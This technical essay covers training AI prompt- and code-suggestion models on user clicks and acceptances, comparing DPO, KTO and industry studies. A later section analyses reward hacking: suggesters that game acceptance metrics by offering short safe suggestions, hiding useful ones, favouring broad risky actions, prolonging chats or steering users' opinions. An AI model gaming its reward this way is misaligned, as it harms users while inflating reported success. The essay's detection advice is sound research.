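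The reward should also depend on what happens after the user accepts a suggestion. Gong and colleagues check how many accepted characters are still in place after 30 seconds and after five minutes, which catches suggestions that people accept and then delete. Users can't take back a sent message in the same way, because the agent acts on it. If accepting "push to main" saves 6 seconds of typing, but 2% of the pushes are mistakes that take five minutes to undo, users lose an average of 6 seconds per push to mistakes, which cancels the benefit. A developer could hold back the reward until the user's next message and replace it with a large penalty if the user asks to undo the push. This would make each training cycle longer.

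Changes to the display can also distort the reward. Gong and colleagues kept the model fixed and stopped the editor from showing an ignored suggestion again in another form. Dismissals per user fell by 22.4%, while acceptances didn't change significantly. If a provider made such a change halfway through a batch, the suggestions from the second half would look better for reasons unrelated to their text.

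Finally, Tab is a separate model, so Cursor can change it a dozen times a day without affecting anything else. A provider whose suggester is also the assistant can't do this, so a display filter is easier to start with. The filter has few weights and needs far fewer choices to train on. It could learn to withhold "push to main", but it couldn't suggest "show me the diff first" instead.

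## Training from stored choices

Most providers update their models far less often than Cursor updates Tab, so they have to train on choices that users made about an older model's suggestions. In the log of those choices, suggestions appear as often as the old model made them, which can be more or less often than the new model does. If the old model never wrote "show me the diff first", the log also can't show whether users would have accepted it.

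A developer can correct the proportions by counting each stored row $w$ times, where

$$w = \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)}$$

In the earlier example, half-and-half data pushed a policy back towards the worse suggestion, "commit this". The new policy suggests "run the tests" 90% of the time and the old one did so 50% of the time, so those rows now count 1.8 times. The "commit this" rows count 0.2 times. The gradient towards "run the tests" becomes

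$$0.5 \times 1.8 \times 0.15 \times 0.1 - 0.5 \times 0.2 \times 0.05 \times 0.9 = +0.009$$

which is exactly what fresh data gave.

The weights can get very large. If the new model makes each token of a 20-token output 10% more likely, the weight is $1.1^{20}$, or about 6.7, and a few such rows can dominate the average. Developers therefore often clip the weights to a narrow range, which undoes part of the correction. With weights clipped to between 0.8 and 1.2, the sum above comes to −0.009, and training moves the wrong way again. Weighting also can't help with suggestions that aren't in the log.

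Two popular methods, DPO and KTO, train on stored choices without estimating this gradient. DPO needs pairs and KTO needs only single verdicts.

### DPO for a row of three

Direct preference optimization (DPO) has the same goal as RLHF, including the penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the model before training. With a penalty of strength $\beta$, the problem has an exact solution, in which the best policy multiplies each output's old probability by a factor that grows with its reward:

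$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Solving for the reward gives $\beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that is the same for every output in that context. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the gap between two rewards, so the extra term cancels. A developer can therefore fit the policy to people's choices directly, without a reward model. For a preferred output $y^+$ and a rejected one $y^-$, the loss is

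$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function.

DPO works well when suggestions appear as a row of three buttons. If a user clicks "run the tests" and passes over "commit this", the two form a preference pair. The same user saw both at once, so how often that user clicks on suggestions doesn't affect the comparison. But a row without a click contains no pair, so if users click in 12% of rows, DPO can't use the other 88%, including the rows where all three suggestions were bad.

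Even a small preference or bias in the log can change the policy a lot. Suppose users choose "run the tests" over "commit this" 60% of the time, or odds of 1.5 to 1. A fully trained policy then multiplies the ratio of the two probabilities by $1.5^{1/\beta}$. With $\beta = 1$ that is a factor of 1.5, but with $\beta = 0.1$, a common setting, it is about 58. At $\beta = 0.1$, even a 52% preference more than doubles the ratio.

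The loss depends only on how likely the model makes the accepted suggestion relative to the rejected one. Training can therefore reduce the loss by making both less likely, as long as the rejected one's probability falls faster. The probability they lose goes to other suggestions, which users may never have seen.

### KTO for grey text

A developer could make pairs from grey text by matching each rejected suggestion with the message the user typed instead, but this would leave out every accepted suggestion. The model might also learn to make typing errors, because only the preferred messages would contain them.

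Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO) uses single yes-or-no labels. Let $u = \log(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x))$ measure how much likelier the suggestion has become since training began, and let $z$ be the average of $u$ over the policy's own outputs. The loss is

$$L_{\text{KTO}} = \begin{cases} \lambda_A\,[1 - \sigma(\beta(u - z))] & \text{if the user accepted} \\ \lambda_R\,[1 - \sigma(\beta(z - u))] & \text{if the user rejected} \end{cases}$$

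The developer chooses the weights $\lambda_A$ and $\lambda_R$, and training treats $z$ as fixed during each update. If users accept a suggestion with probability $p$, differentiating the loss shows that the average push on $u$ is

$$\beta\,\sigma(\beta(u-z))\,[1-\sigma(\beta(u-z))]\,\big[p\lambda_A - (1-p)\lambda_R\big]$$

With $\lambda_A = 0.75$ and $\lambda_R = 0.25$, the last bracket is $p - 0.25$, the average reward in Cursor's simple scheme, so KTO also has a threshold at $p = 0.25$. The factors before the bracket shrink as $u$ moves away from $z$, which makes the updates smaller.

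If acceptances and rejections are weighted equally, training makes a suggestion more likely only when its accept rate is above a threshold of 50%. If users accept 10% of suggestions overall, training then makes nearly every suggestion in the log less likely. Training on equal numbers of acceptances and rejections avoids this, because it moves the threshold to the average accept rate.

Differences between users cancel out in a pair from one row but not in a single label. The developer can reduce their effect by setting the weights separately for each user, much like subtracting each user's average reward.

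### Baidu's clicks and its click predictor

Min and colleagues compared several of these methods on Baidu's assistant. They started from a model fine-tuned on human-written examples and trained it on raw clicks and on data from a click predictor, a smaller model trained on more than 20 million displayed suggestions from two weeks of logs.

The researchers had the suggester generate many lists for each logged conversation and added up the predictor's click probabilities for the suggestions in each list. They used the list with the highest total as the preferred output and one with an unusually low total as the rejected output. The table shows the results for the three follow-up questions and for the eight or so writing instructions. SimPO is a variant of DPO that doesn't use a reference model. Diversity is scored out of 100.

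| Data | Method | Follow-ups: clicks | Diversity | Writing: clicks | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Starting model | 0 | 85.6 | 0 | 81.4 |
| Raw clicks | Fine-tuning | +4.6% | 83.5 | +0.8% | 78.1 |
| Raw clicks | KTO | −1.6% | 86.8 | −1.7% | 82.0 |
| Raw clicks | SimPO | −1.7% | 84.4 | +1.9% | 78.2 |
| Raw clicks | DPO | −1.4% | 83.9 | +1.5% | 76.8 |
| Predictor | Fine-tuning | +19.4% | 80.1 | +4.5% | 75.1 |
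| Predictor | KTO | +30.8% | 77.7 | +7.6% | 72.1 |
| Predictor | SimPO | +33.0% | 79.3 | +17.0% | 70.6 |
| Predictor | DPO | +60.2% | 65.7 | +25.5% | 59.4 |
| Predictor | Full method | +70.4% | 86.0 | +30.7% | 82.1 |

Min and colleagues write that training on raw clicks led to an overall decline on both tasks, which they attribute to noise in users' clicks. The table doesn't support the reported decline for writing instructions, where only KTO did worse than the starting model.

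Noise may not be the main problem with the follow-up questions either. In *From Prompting to Alignment*, a companion paper on the same tasks, Min, Huang and colleagues (2025) made pairs from raw clicks by treating the whole list in which a user had clicked something as preferred and a newly generated list without the clicked suggestion as rejected. No user had seen the rejected list, and the preferred list contained two suggestions that the user had ignored. The published study presumably did the same, since its results are similar. Its DPO result therefore shows little about pairs made from suggestions that appeared side by side.

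The companion paper also covers a single suggested query in the search box. In this setting, the preferred output contains only what the user clicked, and training on raw clicks improved results with every method, from 3.1% with fine-tuning to 7.2% with DPO. Min and colleagues suggest that clicks are less noisy when there is only one suggestion. The result fits the idea that much of the harm in other settings came from giving credit to ignored suggestions.

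Yin and colleagues found something similar at ByteDance. When they fine-tuned Cici's suggester on every row of three suggestions that had a click, including the two ignored ones, click-through rose by 11.3% over a prompted model. They then trained a second model on only the clicked suggestions and used it to write new rows for the suggester to imitate. The gain was 18.0% when the second model was the same type as the suggester, and 24.7% when it was a larger model that used more compute per token.

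### Predicted gains and live gains

The published Baidu paper lists large-scale live tests among its contributions, but the experiment it describes used 10,000 logged queries. Users never saw the new suggestions for those queries, so the reported 70% increase in clicks must be the predictor's estimate. The same kind of predictor was therefore used both to train the suggester and to score its results. A suggester trained this way learns to write suggestions that the predictor overrates as well as ones that people like.

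For its best method, the companion paper reports both the predicted gains on logged queries and the average gain over seven days with live users.

| Task | Predicted gain | Live gain |
|---|---|---|
| Three follow-up questions | +120% | +63% |
| Writing instructions | +56% | +24% |
| One query in the search box | +78% | +42% |

The live gains are large, but only about half the predicted ones. If the published method's 70% estimate shrank in the same way, it would fall to 30 to 40%. Min and colleagues report that the predictor was accurate for models close to the starting one and poor for models far from it, because it had learned from clicks on the starting model's suggestions.

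The small losses from training on raw clicks are also uncertain. On the follow-up questions, DPO lost 1.4% in one paper and 0.5% in the other, and neither paper gives margins of error. The ranking of the methods is more believable than the exact percentages, because the live test produced a broadly similar ranking.

The predictor is also the reason the method needs so few pairs. In the published study, 1,000 pairs gave a predicted gain of 64%, 10,000 gave 70.36%, and 100,000 gave 70.39%. The information about users comes from the 20 million displayed suggestions, and the pairs only transfer it to the suggester. A provider with only 1,000 raw clicks shouldn't expect similar gains.

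### ByteDance's reward model

Yin and colleagues object that a click predictor can do well by learning which conversations attract clicks, without learning which suggestion is better. This is a real risk, since Jiang and colleagues could predict many code-completion choices without looking at the suggestion. ByteDance's reward model therefore learns from pairs of suggestions shown in the same row. The 950,000 pairs cover seven weeks, and the researchers balanced them across languages and kinds of request.

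Instead of a single score, Yin and colleagues' version gives each suggestion a mean $\mu$ and an uncertainty $s$, as if the score came from a bell curve. The chance that users prefer suggestion 1 to suggestion 2 is then approximately

$$\sigma\!\left(\frac{\mu_1 - \mu_2}{\sqrt{1 + \frac{\pi}{8}(s_1^2 + s_2^2)}}\right)$$

where $\pi$ is the number 3.14. If the means are 2 and 0 and there is no uncertainty, the probability is 88%. With $s = 1$ for both suggestions it is 82%, and with $s = 3$ it is 67%. Greater uncertainty moves the prediction towards 50%, so the model can report a high mean for an unfamiliar suggestion without predicting a near-certain click.

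Training this model directly was unstable. The model could reduce its loss by increasing all the means and uncertainties together, and the uncertainties reached about 15. The researchers added a penalty that keeps each $s$ close to 1.

Four reward models scored pairs of suggestions from the same period as the training data, from the following four weeks, and from a different suggester. The numbers are the percentage of pairs in which each model scored the clicked suggestion higher. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

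| Reward model | Same period | Next four weeks | Different suggester |
|---|---|---|---|
| One score, 8 billion parameters | 66.8% | 66.2–67.5% | 58.6% |
| One score, 32 billion parameters | 67.3% | 66.2–68.4% | 60.1% |
| Both suggestions read together, 8 billion | 69.5% | 65.0–66.6% | 56.3% |
| Mean and uncertainty, 8 billion | 67.0% | 66.0–67.8% | 59.0% |

If users click the better of two suggestions only 70% of the time, even a perfect reward model will predict their clicks correctly only 70% of the time, so an accuracy of 67% would be close to the maximum.

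The table also shows the effects of two ways stored data can be out of date. A month's delay did little harm to most of the models, but a change of suggester lowered every model's score by at least seven points. A provider should therefore worry more about which model wrote the suggestions than about how old the log is.

Part of that drop may have another cause. The different suggester was trained on the best-scoring three of 50 candidates, so its suggestions were probably closer to each other in quality. Users would then choose between them more randomly, which would make even a perfect reward model less accurate. Yin and colleagues' measure of confidence also fell, from 0.331 to 0.224, but it depends on both the gap between the means and the uncertainty, so its fall doesn't show whether closer quality contributed to the drop.

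### Correcting for position

ByteDance handles position bias by keeping only rows where the user clicked below the first suggestion, and treating the suggestions above the click as rejected, since the user has probably read them. *What to Edit Next* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same rule in Alibaba's Qwen App, which suggests edits to an image it has just made.

The rule requires a usable suggestion above the click, so Zhang and colleagues lost 44% of their otherwise usable rows. But with the same number of training pairs, the accuracy of a small reward model on held-out clicks rose from 61.9% to 69.0%.

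The rule can also replace one bias with another, because the lower suggestion wins in every pair it creates. Suppose a suggester always puts "run the tests" first and "commit this" second, and everyone reads both. Out of 100 clicks, 70 go to "run the tests" and 30 to "commit this". The rule discards the 70 and keeps the 30, so "commit this" wins every pair in the training data.

Showing the suggestions in random order solves this. With each suggestion on top in half the rows, the rule keeps 35 wins for "run the tests" and 15 for "commit this", so "run the tests" gets the correct 70% of wins. Qwen App picks three of the suggester's roughly six suggestions at random before showing them. If it also shuffles their order, the rule is safe to use there. ByteDance's suggester writes an ordered list, and Yin and colleagues don't mention shuffling it.

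Baidu keeps all the clicks and gives the predictor each suggestion's position, so that it can learn the effect of position separately. In the companion paper, this raised one predictor's AUC from 0.750 to 0.756. (AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen clicked suggestion gets a higher score than a randomly chosen unclicked one.) Every list of three has one suggestion in each position, so the effects of position should largely cancel when the predictor compares whole lists. Baidu's method discards less data than ByteDance's rule, but it also needs the order to vary somewhat. If "run the tests" always comes first, no model can learn how much of its success is due to its position.

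Even with the position rule, clicks can differ greatly from expert opinion. Zhang and colleagues tested their reward models on pairs where experts saw a clear difference in quality. A small model trained on all pairs agreed with the experts 49.0% of the time, no better than guessing. Trained with the position rule and somewhat more pairs, it reached 51.5%, and a model four times as large reached 56.9%.

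### Correcting for drift

As the suggester changes, it starts to write suggestions that have no user reactions in the training data for the predictor or reward model. To address this, Baidu retrains the predictor on the old log after each round of DPO, using the weights $w$ from the start of this section to give more weight to rows that the current suggester would be more likely to write.

With this correction, the predicted gain on follow-up questions rose from 63.1% to 70.5% over several rounds. With a fixed predictor, it rose only to 64.1%. But the correction may be quite crude. Min and colleagues calculate each weight for a whole list, so small changes across many tokens multiply, and most weights probably end up at one of the two clipping limits. They also don't say which round's predictor scored the results, so part of the rise could come from a change of predictor.

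Yin and colleagues at ByteDance try to keep the suggester to text that the reward model can score reliably, rather than reweighting anything. The reward model was trained on suggestions from a reference model, so text that is very unlikely under the reference model is probably unlike that training data. They measure this with perplexity, which is high when a model gives a text low probability, and penalize suggestions with high perplexity. They also subtract the uncertainty $s$ from the reward.

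Other parts of ByteDance's reward check that there are exactly three suggestions and that they are short, different from one another and in the user's language. The researchers first set the weights by logistic regression on pairs of good and bad suggestions, then adjusted them by hand, raising the weight of any part whose score kept falling during training.

To see which parts of the system mattered, the researchers removed them one at a time and counted the useful suggestions in 100 test conversations. A language model marked the suggestions first, and six experts reviewed its marks. The full system produced 80 more useful suggestions than a prompted model, or 0.8 more per row of three. Without the perplexity penalty, the lead fell to 40, and the suggester sometimes produced malformed text that scored well but was useless. Without the click-based reward model, the lead fell to 44.

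The penalty discourages good suggestions as well as nonsense if the reference model rarely produced them. If the reference model almost never wrote "show me the diff first", the penalty discourages the new model from suggesting it, however much users would like it. The only way to find out whether they would is to show it to some of them.

*From Short Video to Clickable Search* (2026) describes a stricter solution from Kuaishou, a short-video app that suggests searches to go with its videos. The method uses reinforcement learning without a reward model. It rewards the suggester when its list shares words with a target list, and matches with high click-through rates count for more. A new suggestion therefore can't get a high score just because a reward model misjudges it. But word overlap can undervalue a suggestion that says much the same thing in different words. On the usual scale from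 0 to 1, "run the unit tests" scores 0.86 against "run the tests", while "execute the test suite" scores only 0.29.

### Keeping the suggestions varied

Training Baidu's predictor with DPO cut the diversity score for its suggested follow-up questions from 85.6 to 65.7. A suggestion gets full marks if it differs from the user's question, the answer and the other suggestions, half marks if it differs from only two of these, and no marks otherwise.

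Adding up click probabilities to score a list encourages repetition. Suppose the best question about fasting has an 8% chance of a click, and two different questions have 6% and 5%. The varied list totals 19%, while a list of three rewordings of the best question totals 24%, so the repetitive list scores higher. But a user who doesn't want one version probably doesn't want the others, and the real click rate for that list may be close to 8%. Baidu's predictor takes the earlier suggestions in the list as input, so it could learn to give repeats lower probabilities. It will have had few repeats to learn from, though, because the starting model's lists were fairly varied.

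Min and colleagues restored diversity in two ways. They never used a repetitive list as the preferred output, and they added pairs of lists with similar predicted clicks but very different diversity, in which the more varied list is preferred. The loss from these extra pairs has a weight of 0.1. Diversity is 86.0 at that weight, compared with 66.2 at a weight of 0.001. Raising the weight to 1 lowers the predicted gain in clicks only from 70.5% to 69.3%.

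GPT-4o scored diversity for both the training pairs and the final results, which may make the method look better than it is. In Min and colleagues' preprint, a separately trained model scored the training pairs, although the results are the same. *Consistency-Aware Online Multi-Objective Alignment for Related Search Query Generation* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, 2025) reports the same conflict between clicks and breadth of topics in related searches.

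In Qwen App, training on clicks with basic safeguards raised the share of redundant suggestions from 17.2% to 28.1%. Zhang and colleagues first added a reward based on the two most similar suggestions in a list, and redundancy fell to 19.1%. An average over all pairs would hide a duplicate. Six suggestions make 15 pairs, so if one pair is identical and the rest have a similarity of 0.2, the average is only about 0.25. Redundancy fell further, to 11.9%, after the researchers put all the rewards on the same scale and let the weights for length and diversity adjust during training.

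A suggester can also repeat itself across conversations, even when the suggestions within each list differ. As a stress test, Zhang and colleagues trained a suggester on the click reward model alone. After 160 steps, its score had risen steeply and only 0.1% of its suggestions were redundant within their list. But 99.9% also appeared for other images, because the suggester had learned to offer the same generic edits almost every time. ByteDance's diversity reward compares only the three suggestions shown together, so to catch this, a developer also has to compare suggestions across conversations.

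### What live users did

ByteDance tested its suggesters on live users for seven days, and Qwen App tested its own for 14 days. Each company gave every version 5% of its traffic and compared click-through with that of a prompted model.

| Training | ByteDance | Qwen App |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | +24.7% | +25.3% |
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning with a click-based reward model | +34.0% | +33.5% |

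The two results are similar, and in both cases most of the gain came from fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning added 7.5% at ByteDance and 6.5% at Qwen App, relative to the fine-tuned model. The uncertainty score added little to ByteDance's total, since an ordinary reward model reached 31.2%.

Qwen App's fine-tuning used no clicks. The researchers made a table of which edits sensibly follow others, had people review it, and used a larger model to write suggestions that fit it. So a provider without a click log might get much of the benefit from good examples. ByteDance's fine-tuning relied on clicked suggestions, but it also used a stronger model to write new ones and filtered them for variety, so its results can't be attributed to clicks alone.

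*Proactive Guidance of Multi-Turn Conversation in Industrial Search* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger gain for another Baidu system that learns from click-based pairs. Its live click-through rate reached 25.3%, a relative gain of 149%, which implies a starting rate of about 10%. The system also got better at following changes in the user's goal, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from training on clicks.

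Qwen App also measured how often users kept the edited image. They kept it 13.7% more often with the fine-tuned suggester than with the prompted model, but only 7.5% more often after the suggester was also trained with reinforcement learning on clicks. With this added training, users clicked 6.5% more often than with fine-tuning alone but kept images about 5.5% less often.

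## How optimising for acceptance goes wrong and how to detect it

Qwen App's rise in clicks and fall in kept images is an example of reward hacking, in which training raises the measured reward without improving what the reward was meant to represent. Training makes whatever earns reward more common, including suggestions that earn it for the wrong reasons. Repetition and malformed text are easy to spot if a developer looks for them, but the failures below are harder to see because the accept rate usually rises.

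### Short, safe suggestions

After almost any answer, some users just want the assistant to carry on, so "continue" is a safe guess. Suppose users accept it 45% of the time and accept "add a test for empty dates" 35% of the time. With $\tau = 0.25$, the average rewards are 0.20 and 0.10. At five characters a second, "continue" saves 1.6 seconds of typing when accepted, while the longer suggestion saves 5.2. After accounting for acceptance rates and subtracting 40 milliseconds per character for reading, "continue" saves an average of 0.4 seconds per display and the longer suggestion saves 0.8, so "continue" gets the higher reward despite saving about half as much time.

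D-K-Deng, in *Adaptive Code AI Agents*, a write-up of a personal project, has a simple formula for this. The chance that a user accepts a suggestion of length $\ell$ is

$$R(\ell) = (1 - e^{-\gamma \ell})\, q^{\ell}$$

The first factor is small for very short suggestions, which are hardly worth accepting. The second shrinks with length because each extra word has a chance $1-q$ of being wrong. With $\gamma = 1$ and $q = 0.9$, the formula gives these values:

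| Length in words | Chance of acceptance | Words saved per display |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 70% | 1.4 |
| 4 | 64% | 2.6 |
| 6 | 53% | 3.2 |
| 10 | 35% | 3.5 |
| 15 | 21% | 3.1 |

With these invented parameters, a two-word suggestion has the highest accept rate, and a ten-word suggestion saves the most words. If reading a word takes a fifth as long as typing it, the best length is six words. For any plausible parameters, a suggester rewarded only for acceptance will tend to stop too early.

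In *When to Show a Suggestion?*, Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2023) found an early sign of this problem in GitHub Copilot. Using records of 168,807 suggestions shown to 535 programmers, they trained a model to predict which ones the programmers accepted (AUC 0.70). To test this prediction as a reward for choosing between suggestions, they took correct solutions to a set of Python exercises, cut them off at different lengths and scored each piece. The highest-scoring piece often contained only the first few lines. Those lines were correct, but a programmer who accepted them would still have most of the function to write.

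The researchers point out that the test has limits. The model had learned only from Copilot's own suggestions, which may have been mostly short, so it may have scored long ones low partly because they were unfamiliar. No one trained a suggester on the scores, so the study doesn't measure the effects of doing so. It does show that an acceptance predictor can prefer worse suggestions, which is a reason for caution about using one as a reward.

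*Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* reports a live test from 2026 in which GitHub replaced two models with one, at first without changing the editor. Users accepted 2.9% more suggestions, a difference well within the margin of error, but the number of accepted characters still in place after 30 seconds fell by 13.3%. That works out to about 16% fewer surviving characters per acceptance. A developer who looked only at acceptances would have missed this loss. GitHub trained the model with a language-model judge and not with live acceptances, so the result doesn't prove that an acceptance reward shortens suggestions.

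GitHub had already suspected that programmers were accepting suggestions that started well, then rewriting them because they were incomplete. It added 908 training examples with longer, complete answers and counted each ten times. It also added a second judge, which fails a suggestion that is less complete than the recorded answer, such as a test without its assertion. The average insertion grew from 38 to 59 characters. Yet the 13.3% loss came after these changes, and several other candidates trained with them also lost a significant amount of surviving text. The loss shrank to 3.3%, which could be chance, only when GitHub changed how the editor requested and displayed suggestions.

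Adding a bonus for length invites more reward hacking. GitHub tried a similar bonus for responses that contained several edits, and the models learned to add pointless ones, such as trivial comments. The median number of edits per response rose from 1.33 to 1.41, while the share that the judge predicted users would accept fell from 34.4% to 30.7%, although these figures compare two groups of nine models that also differed in other ways. For messages, a developer could instead reward the typing time saved by the words the user keeps, minus the time it takes to read the suggestion. A developer should also track the average length of accepted suggestions and the share of acceptances that go to the ten most common ones. If "continue" rises from 5% of acceptances to 30%, the suggester has probably found an easy source of reward.

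### Silence in hard cases

Mozannar and colleagues built their acceptance model mainly to decide when Copilot should show a suggestion. In their two-stage rule, one model first estimates the chance of acceptance from the code and the programmer's recent behaviour. If the chance is clearly too low, Copilot generates nothing. Otherwise it generates a suggestion, and a second model, which also sees the suggestion, decides whether to show it. When the researchers applied the rule to their records, it would have hidden 25.3% of the suggestions, and programmers had rejected 94.7% of those.

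Out of every 100 suggestions, the rule hides about 24 that programmers rejected and 1.3 that they accepted. If the initial accept rate was 30%, it rises to 38%, a relative gain of 28%, and acceptances fall by 4.5%. Cursor and GitHub later reported changes of about this size for newly trained models. A display rule could therefore produce such figures without improving any suggestions.

Some lost acceptances matter more than others. Users might accept "check the time parser too" only 15% of the time, because the time parser is usually fine. But if one acceptance in ten uncovers a bug that would have taken ten minutes to deal with later, showing the suggestion saves an average of 9 seconds. Under the simple reward with $\tau = 0.25$, its average reward is −0.10, so the policy learns to withhold it. Users are least predictable when a problem is unusual, which is also when a good idea can be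 most valuable, so a suggester trained on acceptance will tend to suggest less in those cases.

The programmers in Mozannar and colleagues' study never used the rule, so the study couldn't show how people would respond to it. *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (De Moor, Hrynevich and colleagues, 2026) tested similar rules on live users of JetBrains' editors. It measured both the accept rate and the share of all code that came from completions.

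| Rule tested | Users (two groups) | Accept rate | Share of code from completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide weak suggestions, Java | 151 and 127 | +46.5% | −9.6% |
| Hide weak suggestions, Python | 111 and 94 | +32.9% | −14.0% |
| Hide weak suggestions, Kotlin | 95 and 62 | +47.6% | −13.9% |
| Skip generation, Kotlin | 1,740 and 1,771 | +2.7% | −2.4% |

With so few users, none of the first three losses is statistically significant. But they are all in the same direction, and de Moor and colleagues had predicted a loss from their stored data. A provider that published only the accept rate would report a large success, even though users may have been getting about a tenth less help.

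The last row also shows that a calculation on old logs can mislead, because users change how they work when they see fewer suggestions. The rule blocked about 20% of requests, but the number of suggestions generated per user fell by only 13.8%, since the change in behaviour created about 8% more occasions for a suggestion.

A before-and-after comparison is weaker still. *Pre-Filtering Code Suggestions using Developer Behavioral Telemetry to Optimize LLM-Assisted Programming* (2025) reports that a filter nearly doubled the accept rate, from 18.4% (427 of 2,319) to 34.2% (486 of 1,422). If each suggestion is independent, the difference is far too large to be chance. But the number of acceptances also rose by 59, which a filter can't cause just by hiding suggestions. Something else must have changed between the two periods, such as how much work people did or how much attention they paid to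 the remaining suggestions. Without a group that kept the old version, a reader can't tell how much of the improvement came from the filter.

The simplest safeguard is to report coverage, the share of turns in which the user sees a suggestion, next to the accept rate. Multiplying the two gives acceptances per turn, which a filter can't inflate by hiding suggestions. To collect unbiased training data, the system can ignore the display rule on a small random share of turns, perhaps 2%, and show the suggestion anyway. De Moor and colleagues had to switch off their existing filters to collect such data, which made the product so much worse that they gathered little of it. Random exceptions would spread the same disruption thinly over all users.

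### Suggestions that lead to a worse next turn

People often accept suggestions before checking them. *Reading Between the Lines* (2022), an earlier study of Copilot users by Mozannar's group, found that this habit inflates accept rates, and recommended counting only accepted code that is still there after some time, such as ten minutes. *Insights from the Usage of the Ansible Lightspeed Code Completion Service* (2024) reports a stricter "strong acceptance rate" because users can delete or heavily rewrite what they accept. By that measure, users accepted 49.1% of the tool's suggestions.

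Developers can't count the surviving characters of a sent message, so they have to look at what happened after it was sent. Suppose a program produces several warnings. Users accept the suggestion "fix all the warnings" 45% of the time, and in 20% of those cases the agent changes code it should have left alone. They accept "fix the warning in parse_date()" 35% of the time, and 3% of those fixes go wrong. If an acceptance saves 5 seconds and a bad fix wastes a minute, the broad suggestion loses an average of 3.2 seconds each time it is displayed, while the narrow one saves 1.1. Rewarding acceptance still favours the broad suggestion, because it sounds appealing when the user is deciding.

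Signs that an accepted suggestion went wrong include messages such as "undo that", repeated requests, interrupted agents and reverted files. To compare an old suggester with a new one, the developer can assign users to one or the other at random and count all corrections in each group. This is fairer than comparing accepted suggestions with typed messages, because users tend to accept suggestions in routine situations, where less goes wrong anyway. The developer can then subtract a penalty for corrections from the reward.

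Some suggestions lead to a harmless but unnecessary turn. A user who accepts "explain how this works" gets an answer with another suggestion under it. If the developer judges a suggester by acceptances per user per day, prolonging the conversation improves its score. The developer could detect this by tracking the number of messages per finished task, which would go up while the number of finished tasks stayed the same.

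There is still a case for acceptance as a measure. *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion* (2022) compared Copilot's usage data with users' reports of their own productivity. The researchers were surprised to find that the acceptance rate tracked those reports better than measures of how much accepted code survived did. They suggest that a rough template to work from can be as useful as a perfect but obvious line. A rejected suggestion can also help. *A Transformer-Based Approach for Smart Invocation of Automatic Code Completion* (2024) gives the example of a suggestion that reminds a programmer of the right function but gets its arguments wrong.

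These are good reasons not to count every edit as a failure, but weaker reasons to trust the accept rate, because how productive people feel isn't the same as how much they get done. De Moor and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which experienced developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. The tools have improved a lot since then, but people may still misjudge their own speed.

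### Steering users toward what is offered

Several experiments have tested whether predictive text changes what people write. In one, *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Maurice Jakesch asked more than 1,500 people to write a paragraph on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, and others had a writing assistant slanted for or against social media. People with a slanted assistant were twice as likely to write a paragraph agreeing with it and significantly more likely to hold the same opinion afterwards (Waldron, *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions*, 2023).

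In a larger study, published in *Science Advances* in 2026, 2,582 people across two experiments wrote about political and social issues, some of them with biased autocomplete suggestions. The suggestions moved people's attitudes by nearly half a point on a five-point scale, more than a fixed list of the same arguments did (Dolan, 2026, *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*). Naaman, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that warning people to be careful, both before and after, didn't help.

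About 30% of the people who saw suggestions accepted none of them, and their attitudes shifted too. Reading a suggestion therefore seems to be enough to have an effect, although these people chose not to accept anything and so may have differed from the control group in other ways. They appear in the log only as a row of rejections, so anyone using it to measure steering could miss this effect.

*When Stereotypes GTG* (2024) used a design that a provider could copy. Participants wrote stories on a simulated phone keyboard, either without suggestions or with suggestions that followed or reversed a gender stereotype, for example by making a doctor a woman. The direction varied randomly between stories, so each person saw both kinds and nobody got a one-sided run that might have revealed the study's purpose.

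There are reasons to expect at least some of this to carry over to messages sent to an assistant. Earlier research cited by Buschek, Zürn and Eiband found that people treat single-word suggestions as predictions of their typing but phrases as ideas about what to say. A next-prompt suggestion is a whole message, so people will probably read it as an idea. Suggestions in a search box are the closest equivalent, since they also offer a complete request. *The Search Suggestion Effect (SSE)* (Epstein, Mohr and Martinez, 2018) reports randomised experiments in which such suggestions shifted opinions and voting preferences without people noticing. It is a conference paper by researchers who campaign on the subject, and I would want an independent replication before relying on the size of the effect.

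Other differences suggest that the effect would be weaker for next-prompt suggestions. The researchers slanted the suggestions on purpose and chose topics on which many people have no firm view, whereas a programmer with a failing build usually knows what to ask for. *Reading Between the Lines* also found that programmers accepted only 10.7% of the 234 suggestions they saw while writing instructions for Copilot. The effect is therefore likely to be larger in open-ended conversations, such as planning or asking for advice. It would also change what people do more than what they believe. Someone who is always offered "commit this" may commit more often and review less, without changing their opinion about reviewing.

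A provider can measure this directly by withholding the suggestion at random. If 20% of users ask for the tests without the suggestion, and 30% ask for them when "run the tests" is on screen, the suggestion has changed what 10% of users do. If all of the 30% asked by accepting the suggestion, a third of those acceptances came from people who would otherwise have asked for something else. The extra testing may well be an improvement, but a request that the suggestion caused shouldn't count as a correct prediction. This is another reason to train the suggester on messages from turns without a suggestion.

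### When suggestions come back as user messages

Training the suggester to imitate the user messages in the log also trains it on its own accepted suggestions, so its early tendencies can become permanent.

Suppose that in a common situation, without suggestions, 40% of users would ask to run the tests, 35% would ask to see the changes, and 25% would ask for something else. The suggester offers the most common request, "run the tests", and one in six of the other 60% accept it. In the log, 50% of users ask for the tests and 29% ask to see the changes, so the lead has grown from 5 percentage points to 21.

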